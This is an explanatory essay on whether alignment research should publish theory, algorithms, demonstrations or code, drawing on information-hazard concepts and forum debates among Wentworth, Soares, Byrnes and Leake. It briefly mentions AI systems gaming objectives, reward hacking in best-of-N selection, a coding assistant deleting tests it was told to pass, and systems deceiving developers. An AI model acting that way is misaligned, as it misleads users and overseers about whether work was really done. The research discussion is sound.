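# Whether alignment research should publish links between its theory and applications

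## What a link between theory and application is, and why anyone would withhold it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Much of it is experimental. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study how a trained neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers) computes its outputs. Theoretical alignment researchers use mathematics and conceptual argument to study questions such as how a learning system comes to have goals, or how it should act when it is unsure. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what an AI system can do, whatever its goals. A coding assistant gains capabilities when it can solve harder problems, but if it only stops deleting the tests its user told it to pass, it is better aligned and may not program any better.

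Progress in controlling AI systems is hard to separate from progress in making them stronger, because both draw on the same understanding. An explanation of why a system learns one thing and not another can help with either, so a theorist who has one must decide how much to say about its uses. Someone who expects AI systems to become dangerous before anyone knows how to align them may worry that a result that speeds up both kinds of work will shorten the time left for alignment. Someone who doubts that expectation will see less reason to withhold anything, though they might still worry about ordinary misuse.

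A link is anything published that connects a theory to its use, such as a stated application, an algorithm, a demonstration or code. Without one, readers have to supply the effort and further insight needed to turn the theory into something that works. Writers on the subject call this the theory-practice gap.

### One insight with two uses

A method for out-of-distribution detection lets a neural network recognise inputs unlike its training data. An ordinary image classifier cannot do this. It divides its confidence among the categories it learned, so a network trained only on dogs, cats and teapots will label a photograph of a submarine as one of the three, sometimes with great confidence. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that estimate their own uncertainty, defines out-of-distribution detection as identifying inputs that deviate significantly from the distribution of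 the training data. Researchers disagree about which inputs should count. Some include only objects of an entirely new class, while others also include familiar objects in an unfamiliar style or setting.

Such a detector has clear value for safety. In a forum post he co-wrote, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks says a system could use one to flag the strange input for a human to review, or to switch to acting more cautiously. He hopes that detectors could also expose malicious users, or systems that have learned to game their objectives. The post also lists objections, including that a detector is of little use if it only detects a rogue system when it is too late to stop it.

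Unfamiliarity is also useful to people who want stronger systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A learner that only repeats what has paid off so far will miss better strategies, so designers sometimes add a bonus for trying something new, and for that they need a measure of newness. Random network distillation, a technique from 2018, supplies one with two networks. The first, T, has random weights that never change. The second, P, learns to predict T's output for each situation s that the system meets. The measure is the prediction error:

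n(s) = ‖P(s) − T(s)‖²

P's error is small in situations like those it was trained on and large in unfamiliar ones, so the error distinguishes new situations from old ones without anyone having to label them.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes this measure, which its inventors built for exploration, and uses it to reduce reward hacking in language models. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to represent. It can happen in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is chosen. As N grows, so does the chance that the chosen answer is unlike anything in the scorer's training data and won only because the scorer misjudged it. Penalising unfamiliar answers makes the selection more cautious. Earlier researchers had disputed whether the technique works well for this purpose, but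 the paper's results suggest that it can in language models, if the implementation is right.

In the same year, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) used the measure for its original purpose, encouraging exploration, in language models. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.) The experiments trained three small models on problems from a set of 17,000 in mathematics and used random network distillation to give a bonus for novelty. Schematically, if r is the ordinary reward, n the unfamiliarity and λ its weight, exploration maximises r + λn and caution maximises r − λn, so changing the sign turns one application into the other.

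The capabilities use came first, so this example is not evidence that safety researchers gave anything away. It does show that a reader who knows either use needs little ingenuity to find the other.

### Terms for knowledge that can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the subtypes it describes are relevant to publication. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out one potent possibility among thousands, which spares an adversary the search even if everything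 is already public. Bostrom adds that trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable.

His definition is very broad. It covers knowledge that helps a rival get a job, and a film's ending, which spoils the film for whoever hears it. Participants in the online forums where alignment theorists discuss their work wanted a narrower word, and some settled on "exfohazard", meaning information that is harmful to spread but doesn't harm the person who learns it. The smallpox genome is a fair example, since reading it hurts nobody but one might still prefer that nobody could read it. Forum participants also objected to the whole vocabulary, because people with something to hide can call an embarrassing fact a hazard and sound public-spirited.

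Knowledge is dual-use if people can use it both for its intended purpose and for a harmful one. Biotechnology is a familiar example. Bostrom observes that it helps fight disease but also threatens to supply weapons against people, since DNA synthesis machines are becoming more available and the genomes of Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus are in public databases. In AI, the harmful use need not involve an enemy or ill will. A company with excellent intentions can cause harm by using an alignment idea to build a stronger system sooner. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, where progress in a field creates new powers with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing.

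*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for the specific worry about alignment research, which is that work on a safety goal can raise a system's general capabilities as a side effect. These capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. One of the paper's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Its advocates present RLHF as a way to teach a model what people want. But people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences over ordinary tasks tends to produce a smarter model. Work that raises capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of safety.

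Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway, not that capabilities are bad. This applies differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety goal and some correlate of general capabilities.

Their worked example is detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the results are favourable. Among ordinary classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the more accurate ones are also better at spotting anomalies, but some methods improve the spotting without much change in accuracy. In a forum post, Hendrycks goes further and calls externalities "especially easy to avoid" here, since most researchers take a finished model and only try to extract a better warning signal from it.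 This is true of the finished model, but somebody may train the next one with that signal as a bonus for exploration. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest a game-playing score as a correlate of capabilities. A test of that sort would be more likely to catch this second use than a test of accuracy on photographs, so whether researchers find an externality can depend on which test they use.

### Four kinds of link

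Links differ in how much they reveal. This reference divides them into four kinds below, a division the literature does not use. Suppose a theorist publishes a theorem about when one network's error in predicting another tracks how unfamiliar an input is, and the paper mentions no use for it.

The smallest link is a sentence that names the application, for example by saying that results of this kind might let a classifier decline to guess, or might help a learning system explore. Such a sentence is easy to write, and the reader still has to work out how to apply the results. But the reader learns from it which of a great many theorems to work on, so it carries what Bostrom would call an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

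An algorithm lists the steps, such as fixing one random network, training a second to predict its outputs on familiar data, comparing the two on each new input, and raising an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. A competent programmer can build something from these steps without knowing whether it will work or how to make the choices they leave open, of which there are usually many. One such choice in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* is which of the language model's layers should supply the features that the predictors use. Preliminary experiments gave a cleaner signal with several intermediate layers than with the last layer alone, which a programmer would be unlikely to learn from a theorem.

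A demonstration is a published result showing that the idea works on a real system. Here it might be a table of ImageNet results in which a large classifier flags photographs of kinds of objects that weren't in its training data and still classifies the others correctly. The table may add little to the recipe, but most ideas in machine learning fail when tried, so it gives readers more reason to expect this one to work. Bostrom makes the same point about the atomic bomb: merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it.

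Released code removes most of the remaining labour because it includes every choice that the algorithm left open. The reader can run the detector, check the claim and adapt the program to another purpose, including the opposite one. In Bostrom's terms, released code is closest to a data hazard.

Each kind reveals more than the last if it includes the ones before it, as a normal research paper with code does. But a company can demonstrate a working detector without publishing the algorithm, so outsiders learn that such a detector is possible and have to work out how to build it. How much each kind adds also depends on the reader. An expert already working on exploration might need only the sentence, while an engineer with a product to ship might ignore anything less than the code.

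### Three separate decisions

Arguments about withholding often run together three decisions: whether to do the research, whether to publish the theory, and whether to publish the link.

Not doing the research is the most thorough way to keep a result from spreading. Bostrom mentions investing less in finding certain things out as a milder alternative to censorship or secrecy. But this may achieve little. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a researcher recalls giving up ambitious capabilities projects for fear of their effects, and each time seeing somebody else do the same thing soon afterwards. This is one person's memory, and it concerns capabilities research, where many people are looking for the same results. Perhaps nobody else would find an obscure result in alignment theory. The same researcher suspected that colleagues who dismissed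 the problem were partly rationalising, because they wanted to continue their work and saw nobody else worrying.

Researchers who have worked out both a theory and its link to an application can still publish the theory alone. For example, they can publish the theorem about prediction errors in a journal without mentioning classifiers or exploration. Other theorists can then check and extend it, but readers who want the application have to work it out themselves.

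In 2022 a commenter on a forum post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised the question with this example. Suppose someone had a way to make a classifier report, alongside its percentages for dog, cat and teapot, a percentage for inputs outside its training distribution. Should that person run a big test on ImageNet to learn privately whether the idea scales, and then tell no one? The commenter assumed the research would go ahead, but didn't specify whether the theory would be published. Keeping the test secret would withhold the evidence of whether the idea scales. The test would still be useful, because without it the researcher wouldn't know whether there was anything worth hiding. But if it succeeded and stayed secret, everyone else who wanted a working detector for safety would go without one.

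Wentworth thinks theorists can usually publish their theory as long as they withhold demonstrations, because few people act on an idea that nobody has shown to work. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on alignment theory, announced a stricter policy called nondisclosed-by-default, which kept both theory and links internal unless someone decided to release them. Others would publish both, because they think alignment needs many people who can build on one another's results and developers who will use them. A fourth group would decide project by project, weighing how much each result helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities.

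## The case for publishing theory and withholding demonstrations

John Wentworth made this case in a 2022 forum post on principles of privacy for alignment research. He starts from the premise that the hard and useful parts of alignment are largely about understanding intelligence and agency (roughly, what makes something act in pursuit of goals). Progress on them therefore tends to help capabilities too. Another forum essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, starts from much the same premise and adds a guess that the first big gains in capabilities will come before those in alignment. Alignment would then always be catching up, because each attempt to aim a system would give someone else the means to build a stronger one.

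Wentworth thinks most theorists don't need to withhold their work, because hardly anyone will use what they publish. He was not very sure of this, and wrote that he didn't much trust his own judgment on security. He asked readers to argue with him, and several did.

### Why most theory goes unused

Wentworth calls his default assumption "nobody cares". He says the median paper has about zero citations, excluding self-citations, and that most citations come from people who noticed the paper was vaguely related to their work and didn't read all of it. He also says the median number of people who make any effort to use an idea is zero. He gives no data for these claims. And a median can be zero even if a few papers have thousands of users, so it is weak evidence about the rare result that would be dangerous.

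He also says that ideas normally have a "memetic reproduction rate" below one. The comparison is with an infectious disease: each person who picks up the idea passes it on, on average, to fewer than one other person. If the rate is R and k people hear of the idea from its author, the number who ever hear of it is

k + kR + kR² + … = k / (1 − R)

If an idea starts with 20 readers and each person who learns of it tells an average of 0.5 new people, it reaches 40 people in total and then stops spreading. At a rate of 0.9 it reaches 200. Above one, it keeps spreading until it runs out of people who might be interested. An author who relies on obscurity therefore has to worry less about the first 20 readers than about anything that would raise the rate.

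The theory-practice gap limits how often theory gets applied. Most theoretical ideas do little when applied, including most of those that sound good to intelligent people. The useful ones typically take months or more to apply, and often need further insights or components that nobody has built yet. Few people try, because practitioners have learned to wait for evidence that an idea works before they spend time on it, and Wentworth thinks they are right to do so.

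A striking demonstration (a "flashy demo", in his words) removes both protections. It shows practitioners that somebody has already put the theory into practice, so they have a reason to pay attention and can expect their own efforts to succeed. If the paper also explains the method, they have much less work to do.

Under Wentworth's rule, researchers can still publish some links between theory and applications. For instance, they could publish the theorem about prediction errors, and could probably add that it might help a classifier flag strange photographs, but should hold back the impressive ImageNet results. He expects even finished code to go mostly unnoticed without a striking demonstration. In his example, a software library that is 95% complete has no users, because people who need what it does will probably start from scratch, and one that is 100% complete has few, because few people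 ever find it. On this view, the number of people who look at a work matters more than how much of it is published.

### Three conditions and a commitment

Wentworth thinks theorists can mostly stop worrying about privacy if they publish no striking demonstrations, have little name recognition outside alignment, and do work that would not immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

The second condition exists because reputation, like a demonstration, can draw practitioners' attention to a theory. Practitioners who would ignore a stranger's theorem may read one from someone with high status or a record of interesting results, even before anybody has tried it. Most theorists have no such reputation, so Wentworth considers this irrelevant to most of them most of the time.

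But a theorist can become well known later, and her old papers will still be public. Suppose she publishes five papers that nobody outside alignment reads, and six years later finds something that would make her famous. If she publishes it, her new readers may go back through the other five. Wentworth therefore warns that anyone who relies on obscurity has to commit to staying uninteresting, at least until she is confident that the earlier work won't speed up capabilities dangerously. She may have to stop seeking status outside the field and keep her most interesting later work secret.

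He thinks this will seldom be much of a sacrifice, because the earlier theory will almost always prove unimportant for capabilities, and once its author sees that, she is free to become famous. But the commitment restricts her mainly when the early work was unusually important, which is also when she would most want to be heard and when breaking the commitment would do the most harm. She has only her own resolve to hold her to it. One commenter objected more generally that an alignment idea helps only if somebody uses it, so obscurity defeats the purpose of the work.

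### When to say less

Wentworth concedes that "nobody cares" is a single layer of protection with no backup, so he proposes two stricter levels for work that doesn't meet his conditions.

The first level, "keep it to yourself", is for research that could significantly advance capabilities without much further work. The author doesn't publish the result and may not tell anyone at all, depending on how directly it bears on capabilities. A handful of interested readers is harmless for most theory, but here one of them might notice the gain and produce the striking demonstration that the author had avoided. The aim is for nobody to try the idea publicly, which doesn't require extreme precautions. Wentworth wouldn't much mind if a government's surveillance programme read such a result in his online documents, because spies who steal a secret have little reason to publish it, and he doesn't expect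 the result to give them a dangerous system by itself.

The second level, "active adversary", is for cases where the author does expect something like that. He tries to keep the work safe even from spy agencies. He thinks this is necessary only if an adversary is likely to be paying attention and the research would allow a very large gain in capabilities with no significant theory-practice gap to cross first. He reasons that spying costs money and that an agency would ignore most theorists for the same reasons other machine learning researchers do. He offers no advice on how to achieve such security, because he doesn't think he is good at it, and he hopes few people will need it.

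Most secrecy should also be temporary. A researcher whose idea might matter for capabilities can keep it private while testing it on a limited use, and can usually release it afterwards, since most ideas will turn out not to matter much. This partly answers the commenter who asked about a secret ImageNet test. If the detector works, the result may belong at a stricter level, though Wentworth's post doesn't say how successful it would have to be.

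One of his smaller rules is that an idea people have already discussed in public is probably safe to discuss again, unless the person raising it has a large following, because its failure to catch on is evidence that it doesn't spread easily. Another is that researchers should be careful about telling other alignment researchers. He writes that nobody, including alignment researchers, can yet tell a safe program from a dangerous one, so a well-meaning colleague might run a dangerous one. Telling colleagues is less risky if the only worry is that the idea will become public, because a person who leaks private work loses the group's trust.

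### A guess about the time it takes

In the comments, Wentworth put numbers on his claim. He guessed that if a theorist published 95% of the insights an application requires, the average time before an outsider implemented it would fall by perhaps 10%. If the theorist published all of the insights but no striking demonstration, he guessed the time would fall by perhaps 20%. By an outsider he meant anyone but himself, his immediate friends and his co-workers.

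If T is the average wait when the theorist publishes nothing, the wait after publication is (1 − 0.1)T in the first case and (1 − 0.2)T in the second. If T is five years, the wait falls to four and a half years in the first case and four in the second, so publishing the whole theory shortens the wait by one year. If T is ten years, it shortens the wait by two.

These are guesses. Wentworth offered no past cases to support them, only the example of the software library, and he qualified both numbers with "maybe". He also gave no figure for the wait after publishing the theory and the demonstration together, which is needed to know what an author gains by withholding the demonstration. He presumably thinks that wait is much shorter than four years. If it were nearly as long, withholding the demonstration would achieve almost nothing. The estimates also depend on readers being humans with limited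 time, which could change with AI systems that implement papers.

An average can also conceal a good deal. A wait of four years instead of five might mean that every possible user gets there a year sooner. It might equally mean that four times in five nobody notices the theory and the wait stays at five years, while one time in five somebody sees at once what to do with it and the wait disappears:

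0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

Someone who wants a little more time for alignment might treat the two cases alike, but anyone who fears a sudden jump in capabilities should be much more worried about the second.

### Readers who know what they are looking for

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth was thinking about the wrong readers. Byrnes worries about the few pioneers working towards the next big idea in AI long before it arrives. These people are insightful, recognise important ideas when they see them, and search where most people don't. Byrnes doesn't much care about the many ordinary practitioners who follow whatever is popular or immediately useful.

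He compares the most impressive AI system with the fastest man-made object. Suppose the record-holder is a train, and newspapers are covering a competitor's better train. Someone else wants to build the first rocket ship but can't make the prototype work without better heat-resistant tiles. That person will ignore the news about trains and read the obscure literature on tiles. A theorist who writes for that literature can't count on being overlooked. Withholding a demonstration won't help much either, because the rocket builder knows what the tiles are for and can test them.

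Ideally, Byrnes says, a researcher would work out the whole path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do), tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything on that path, however useless it looks today. He admits that this is hard to do. An author who could do it would already know how to build AGI. Other authors have to guess which of their results a pioneer would want, which makes the advice much less definite.

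Wentworth agreed that a pioneer of this sort would probably build the first AGI. He considered three reasons his own work might not be dangerous, but decided he couldn't rely on them. A pioneer might never find his writing, but there is so little technical work on abstraction, his subject, that anyone searching for it could easily come across his. Pioneers who found it on an alignment forum would probably also see a lot about the risks, but they might build the system anyway. They would have no demonstration to help them choose a theory, but he expected them to recognise the right one after a few days' attention. He concluded that obscurity protects less against pioneers than against most people, because pioneers don't need anyone to point out the key ideas.

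This is a large concession, though he didn't say that theorists should stop publishing. He thought that someone who already knows what to look for will work out the key ideas with or without him. He would most like such people to find an invitation to work on alignment in his obscure papers, and he wondered what would have persuaded his younger self. Byrnes gave that kind of consideration some weight, but he himself takes insights from writers such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun while ignoring their views on alignment, which he thinks are foolish, and other people might read him the same way.

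The remaining disagreement is about how long a pioneer would be stuck. If the rocket builder would invent the tiles in a month, an author who publishes them does little harm and may gain a recruit. If nobody else is working on tiles and the builder would need ten years, the paper could make a very large difference. Wentworth's own observation that few people do technical work on abstraction suggests the longer wait, because a pioneer would have few other places to look. He held these views in 2022, when he said he still had to work out what else the concession should change. Two years later, a reader returned to the thread to ask how he had changed his mind.

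Another commenter pointed out that authors control only their own demonstrations. Other alignment researchers may build on a theory, and others on their work, until someone produces the striking result, even if hardly anyone has read the original paper. The commenter expected the field to grow a great deal within a decade, which would make such chains more likely. Wentworth acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that a growing field would help alignment ideas spread, and that this was a problem for his model. He thought some of the theory could still stay obscure. For example, interpretability tools need many users, but the theory of how an AI system's values might drift may not.

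### The last missing piece

A further objection is that the rule would fail once an author had something worth withholding. An author who follows it for years publishes nearly everything, because each piece of research looks unlikely to matter. Eventually one new insight combines with the earlier work into something that would clearly advance capabilities, and the author stops publishing. By then, the commenter who raised this objection argued, 95% of what anyone needs is already public. Another researcher might find the missing piece and post it without considering the risk. Outsiders may also be paying more attention by that time, because a group with a real alignment solution would presumably be trying to influence companies and governments.

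Wentworth answered that, on the estimates above, publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the wait by only about a tenth. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if the first 95% take six months off a five-year wait and the complete set takes off a year, the last 5% save as much time as all the rest. That is a good reason to hold back the final piece, but the commenter expected somebody else to supply it, in which case the author could not withhold it.

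He also doubted that the outside attention would come. Anyone able to solve alignment, he argued, must understand the core of intelligence well enough to easily build AGI themselves, and so wouldn't need to persuade a company or government to use their solution. The commenter asked whether they might still need a striking demonstration to attract money and staff, which would lead people back to the published theory. Wentworth replied that the field already had access to probably hundreds of millions of dollars for a worthwhile project, and that money is a good substitute for attention. His answer assumes that the theorists will build the system themselves. If an existing company builds it, the theorists will have to convince that company, and a demonstration is the obvious way to do so.

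Wentworth accepted one part of the objection. He agreed that work useful for alignment is also the work most likely to matter for capabilities, so the papers he might regret publishing are concentrated among those that could have helped. Suppose a theorist writes 100 papers, five of which are useful for alignment. Four of those five also advance capabilities, as does one of the other 95. The theorist can truthfully say that only 5% of the papers carry risk, but the figure is 80% among those useful for alignment.

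## The case for keeping theory private as well

Wentworth's rule assumes that a theorist knows the application she is supposed to withhold. If other people first discover it ten years later, only keeping the theory private would have made a difference. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, gave this reason among others for the institute's nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which it would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety.

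MIRI's research was unusually abstract. Soares calls its aim "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he had cleared this up by learning the coherent concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out. MIRI wanted concepts of that quality for "optimization" and for "aiming" an AI system at a task. Some of its newer projects also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network's numbers during training. MIRI hoped to find something easier to understand and align. Soares guessed that most outsiders would find this work of only academic interest, but he still kept the technical details private.

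### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares uses two analogies for what a successful theory of alignment might turn out to be like. The first is interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation returns a single number with a small rounding error, which can grow over many steps. Interval arithmetic works with a lower and an upper bound instead. If a number lies somewhere between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3:

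√[4, 9] = [2, 3]

Working out how to do this takes careful thought about rounding errors, and the method doesn't make any calculation faster. People use it only to be sure the error is no larger than they assumed. Soares says that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to explain, so that the people building powerful systems would adopt them.

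The second analogy is probability theory. The theory alone isn't enough to recognize a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. A theory of how to aim an AI system might likewise start new lines of capabilities research, and Soares is much less sure that publishing it would do any good.

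He thinks it is very hard to tell in advance which other ideas an insight will lead to, so a researcher who has just had an insight can't know which analogy fits. He concludes that MIRI should be conservative and accept delays, possibly very long ones.

Probability theory also shows how long a delay might have to be. Mathematicians began developing it in the seventeenth century, and neural networks became good at classifying photographs only in the 2010s. Keeping it secret for that long would have been impossible, and would have deprived everyone of medical statistics. Soares accepts a version of this point. He writes that the danger matters less if AGI is near, because abstract work would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of its value would come from applying it directly to existing systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he didn't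 want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI's governance researchers, cites forecasts whose median dates for AI systems automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Anyone who believes those forecasts now has less reason, by Soares's own argument, to worry about what an abstract theorem might inspire decades later.

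Soares and Wentworth agree that hardly anyone uses this kind of theory. Soares writes that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He compares MIRI's unfinished work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, hundreds of pages on electromagnetism that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Wentworth infers from the lack of readers that publishing does little harm, while Soares infers that withholding does little harm. Both inferences are fair for the typical reader, so the decision depends on the occasional reader who would build on the work. That might be the pioneer Byrnes worries about, or an outside researcher working on the same alignment problems, for whom Soares says withholding would be a real loss.

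### Thinking behind closed doors

Soares also expects secrecy to speed up MIRI's research on balance, even though it substantially hampers recruitment, feedback and funding. He says researchers tend to shy away from insights that might help capabilities until they have thought through the consequences, which they usually haven't done because it takes a lot of effort. The ideas they avoid may include most of the deep ones they are looking for. If they know their ideas will stay private, they can have them first and worry about the consequences afterwards.

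Soares's evidence is what researchers said about themselves. Several at MIRI, including Soares, reported the flinch. MIRI also set up closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Soares doesn't say how many people took part, and he doesn't compare what they produced in closed and open settings. A retreat also changes more than secrecy, since people there have fewer interruptions, and Soares himself thinks they concentrate better when they aren't imagining how their work will look to others.

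Even if the reports are accurate, they support a weaker policy than MIRI's. The gain comes from letting researchers share an idea with colleagues before anyone has checked whether it is dangerous, and doing the check before MIRI publishes it. A group could work that way and still publish nine in ten results a month later. Soares might answer, perhaps correctly, that researchers would hesitate again if they expected publication. His evidence can't settle this, because releasing results was difficult in all the settings he describes.

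### Interpretability that succeeds

Five years later Soares applied a similar argument to research on working systems. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* shows why interpretability might be dangerous as well as useful. According to the post, Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, thinks designers currently try many techniques and keep whatever scores well. He hopes better tools could help them understand why their models work and how to improve them. He regards this as good for safety, because designers who know why a system works should also have a better idea of how it might fail. But they could also use that knowledge to make models more capable.

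In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) expected that an interpretability field successful enough to matter would come across serious capabilities improvements before it made anyone safe, so it would have to start working privately before then. He still supported the field and called it some of the best incremental work that many people can do. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and thought that closing it would hinder growth he considered important. He didn't claim to have a good solution and left researchers to weigh the downsides themselves. He also thought that making open capabilities research private was much more important.

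It is hard to know when to stop publishing. If nobody can predict what an insight will lead to, as Soares argued in 2018, researchers may not notice that they are approaching a dangerous one. He could reply that the progress of a whole field is easier to judge than the consequences of a single result. But a field that stops too late has already published most of the pieces, which was also an objection to Wentworth's rule. A sudden silence could also alert competitors, as Bostrom warned.

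Soares proposes a network across organisations to reduce the drawbacks of keeping research private. Its members would commit not to use their understanding to advance capabilities and would share freely with one another. He doesn't say who would admit members or check that they kept their word. One commenter suggested nondisclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these measures would slow research.

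The larger such a network is, the more likely it is to leak. If each of n members has an independent chance q of leaking a result in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per member, this is about 37% for 100 members and 90% for ten, but ten people will have fewer ideas. A commenter on a later post similarly argued that a community large enough to compete will attract spies, and that one divided into small enough compartments to keep them out won't be lively enough to solve alignment.

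AI companies may already be keeping some alignment research private, though for other reasons. In *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Tan (2026) conjectures that the companies have a store of results they can never publish because the results are too closely related to capabilities secrets, such as post-training methods. If he is right, the people building the strongest systems have this knowledge and independent alignment researchers don't. Soares's network was meant to keep such knowledge among people who had promised not to use it to build stronger systems.

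### Leake's stricter rule

Tamsin Leake, founder of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, argued in a 2024 forum post that nearly all ideas about AI should stay in private communication between trusted alignment researchers. *Orthogonal*, Leake's earlier announcement of the organisation, had proposed a less restrictive default of unlisted posts, which anyone with the link can read.

Leake argues that alignment has to succeed before capabilities researchers build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Publishing therefore makes sense only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and Leake gives several reasons why it usually won't. Capabilities research has far more people and money. An aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so someone who copies it carelessly may build something dangerous. Alignment also needs more work that has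 to happen in sequence than capabilities does, and extra people can't speed that work up. If people who take alignment seriously tend to reason better, they are also more likely to have the ideas they need already, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

The post also answers people who think their own case is an exception. An idea that is already public can become better known, and Leake would rather not spread it further, even when it is mostly too late to contain it. A small contribution to capabilities still pushes in the wrong direction. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't help either, because the warning shows readers which ideas are powerful.

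Leake had no good answer for where researchers should share their work instead. No suitable infrastructure existed, so Leake advised them to keep their ideas to themselves, and to stop thinking about AI if that proved too hard. A researcher who follows this advice loses the benefit that Soares reported, since Soares's colleagues could at least talk freely to each other. One reply to Leake said that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking in paranoid secrecy. Another said that researchers were already too scared to say things, and that it was worse when they became too scared to think about them.

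In the discussion, Leake relaxed the rule. Asked which research was good to publish, Leake named work on what an AI system's goals should be, as opposed to how to give it those goals, and included decision theory and several other abstract subjects. Leake warned that even some of this work could backfire if an irresponsible company used it. The exception covers much of MIRI's older theory but not published interpretability research, which Soares still wanted to see grow in 2023. Leake also said that the post was meant to make people consider whether to publish, because many do so by default.

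### From not knowing to not publishing

Neither Soares nor Leake can justify secrecy merely by pointing out that nobody knows how others will use an idea. Suppose that publishing a harmless insight gains alignment b months relative to capabilities, and publishing a dangerous one loses it h months. If p is the probability that an insight is dangerous, publishing is better on average when

(1 − p)b > ph, or p < b / (b + h)

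If publishing a harmless insight gains one month and publishing a dangerous one loses nine, publishing does more harm than good on average when the probability that the insight is dangerous is above 10%. A theorist who can't tell which kind she has doesn't know whether the probability is above 10%, and she may not know how many months publishing would gain or lose either.

Soares's best answer is that the researcher can publish a private result later, whereas she can't withdraw a public one. But waiting helps only if she learns something in the meantime, and he thinks an insight's consequences may take five or ten years to appear. He acknowledges that a late release leaves others less time to build on the result and makes it more likely that somebody else will find it independently. So b shrinks while she waits, and h may shrink too.

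Leake's case is stronger here because it bears on b. If published alignment work rarely helps anyone align anything, b is close to zero and even a small risk justifies not publishing. The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Leake's post thought this was probably the main disagreement. If all so-called alignment work did nothing for alignment, and was perhaps capabilities work in disguise, the commenter wrote, people should indeed stop publishing it and arguably stop doing it. But Leake then needed to show that the work was useless, and mostly assumed this. If the work is useful, the commenter added, one would expect research aimed at alignment to advance alignment more than it advances a neighbouring subject.

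The same reply challenged Leake's claim that alignment researchers have less need of other people's ideas. Someone working on capabilities can make a change, train a model and see whether its error falls. It is much harder to check a theory about whether future systems will deceive their developers, so alignment researchers may depend more on colleagues to tell them when they have gone astray. (Like Wentworth, the reply's author thought that capabilities researchers need proven ideas more than new ones.)

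Another researcher argued against Leake from the imbalance in numbers. More than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety. If safety researchers are about as able as the others, then even if they all switched to capabilities full time, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. Suppose dangerous AI and a solution to alignment are both ten years away, and that ending publication would halve the rate of safety research. Alignment would then take 20 years. Dangerous AI would be delayed only to 11 years, even if publication had been speeding up capabilities by the full 10%.

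The conclusion depends on the 50% figure, which was an assumption. Secrecy could be worthwhile if it slowed alignment by only 2%. Leake also rejected head count as a measure of influence, citing RLHF, a safety technique that let OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turn strange text predictors into a generally useful product. A few such results could outweigh a large difference in head count. The other researcher doubted that RLHF was such a case, but agreed that the conclusion would change if safety researchers often made such discoveries.

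### From a house policy to a proposed law

MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), and now concentrates on persuading governments to halt the development of more general AI. It publishes this work openly, and its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), links to the full text of six new papers on AI governance. Papers on treaties and inspections don't explain how to build anything, so publishing them doesn't show that MIRI has changed its mind about secrecy.

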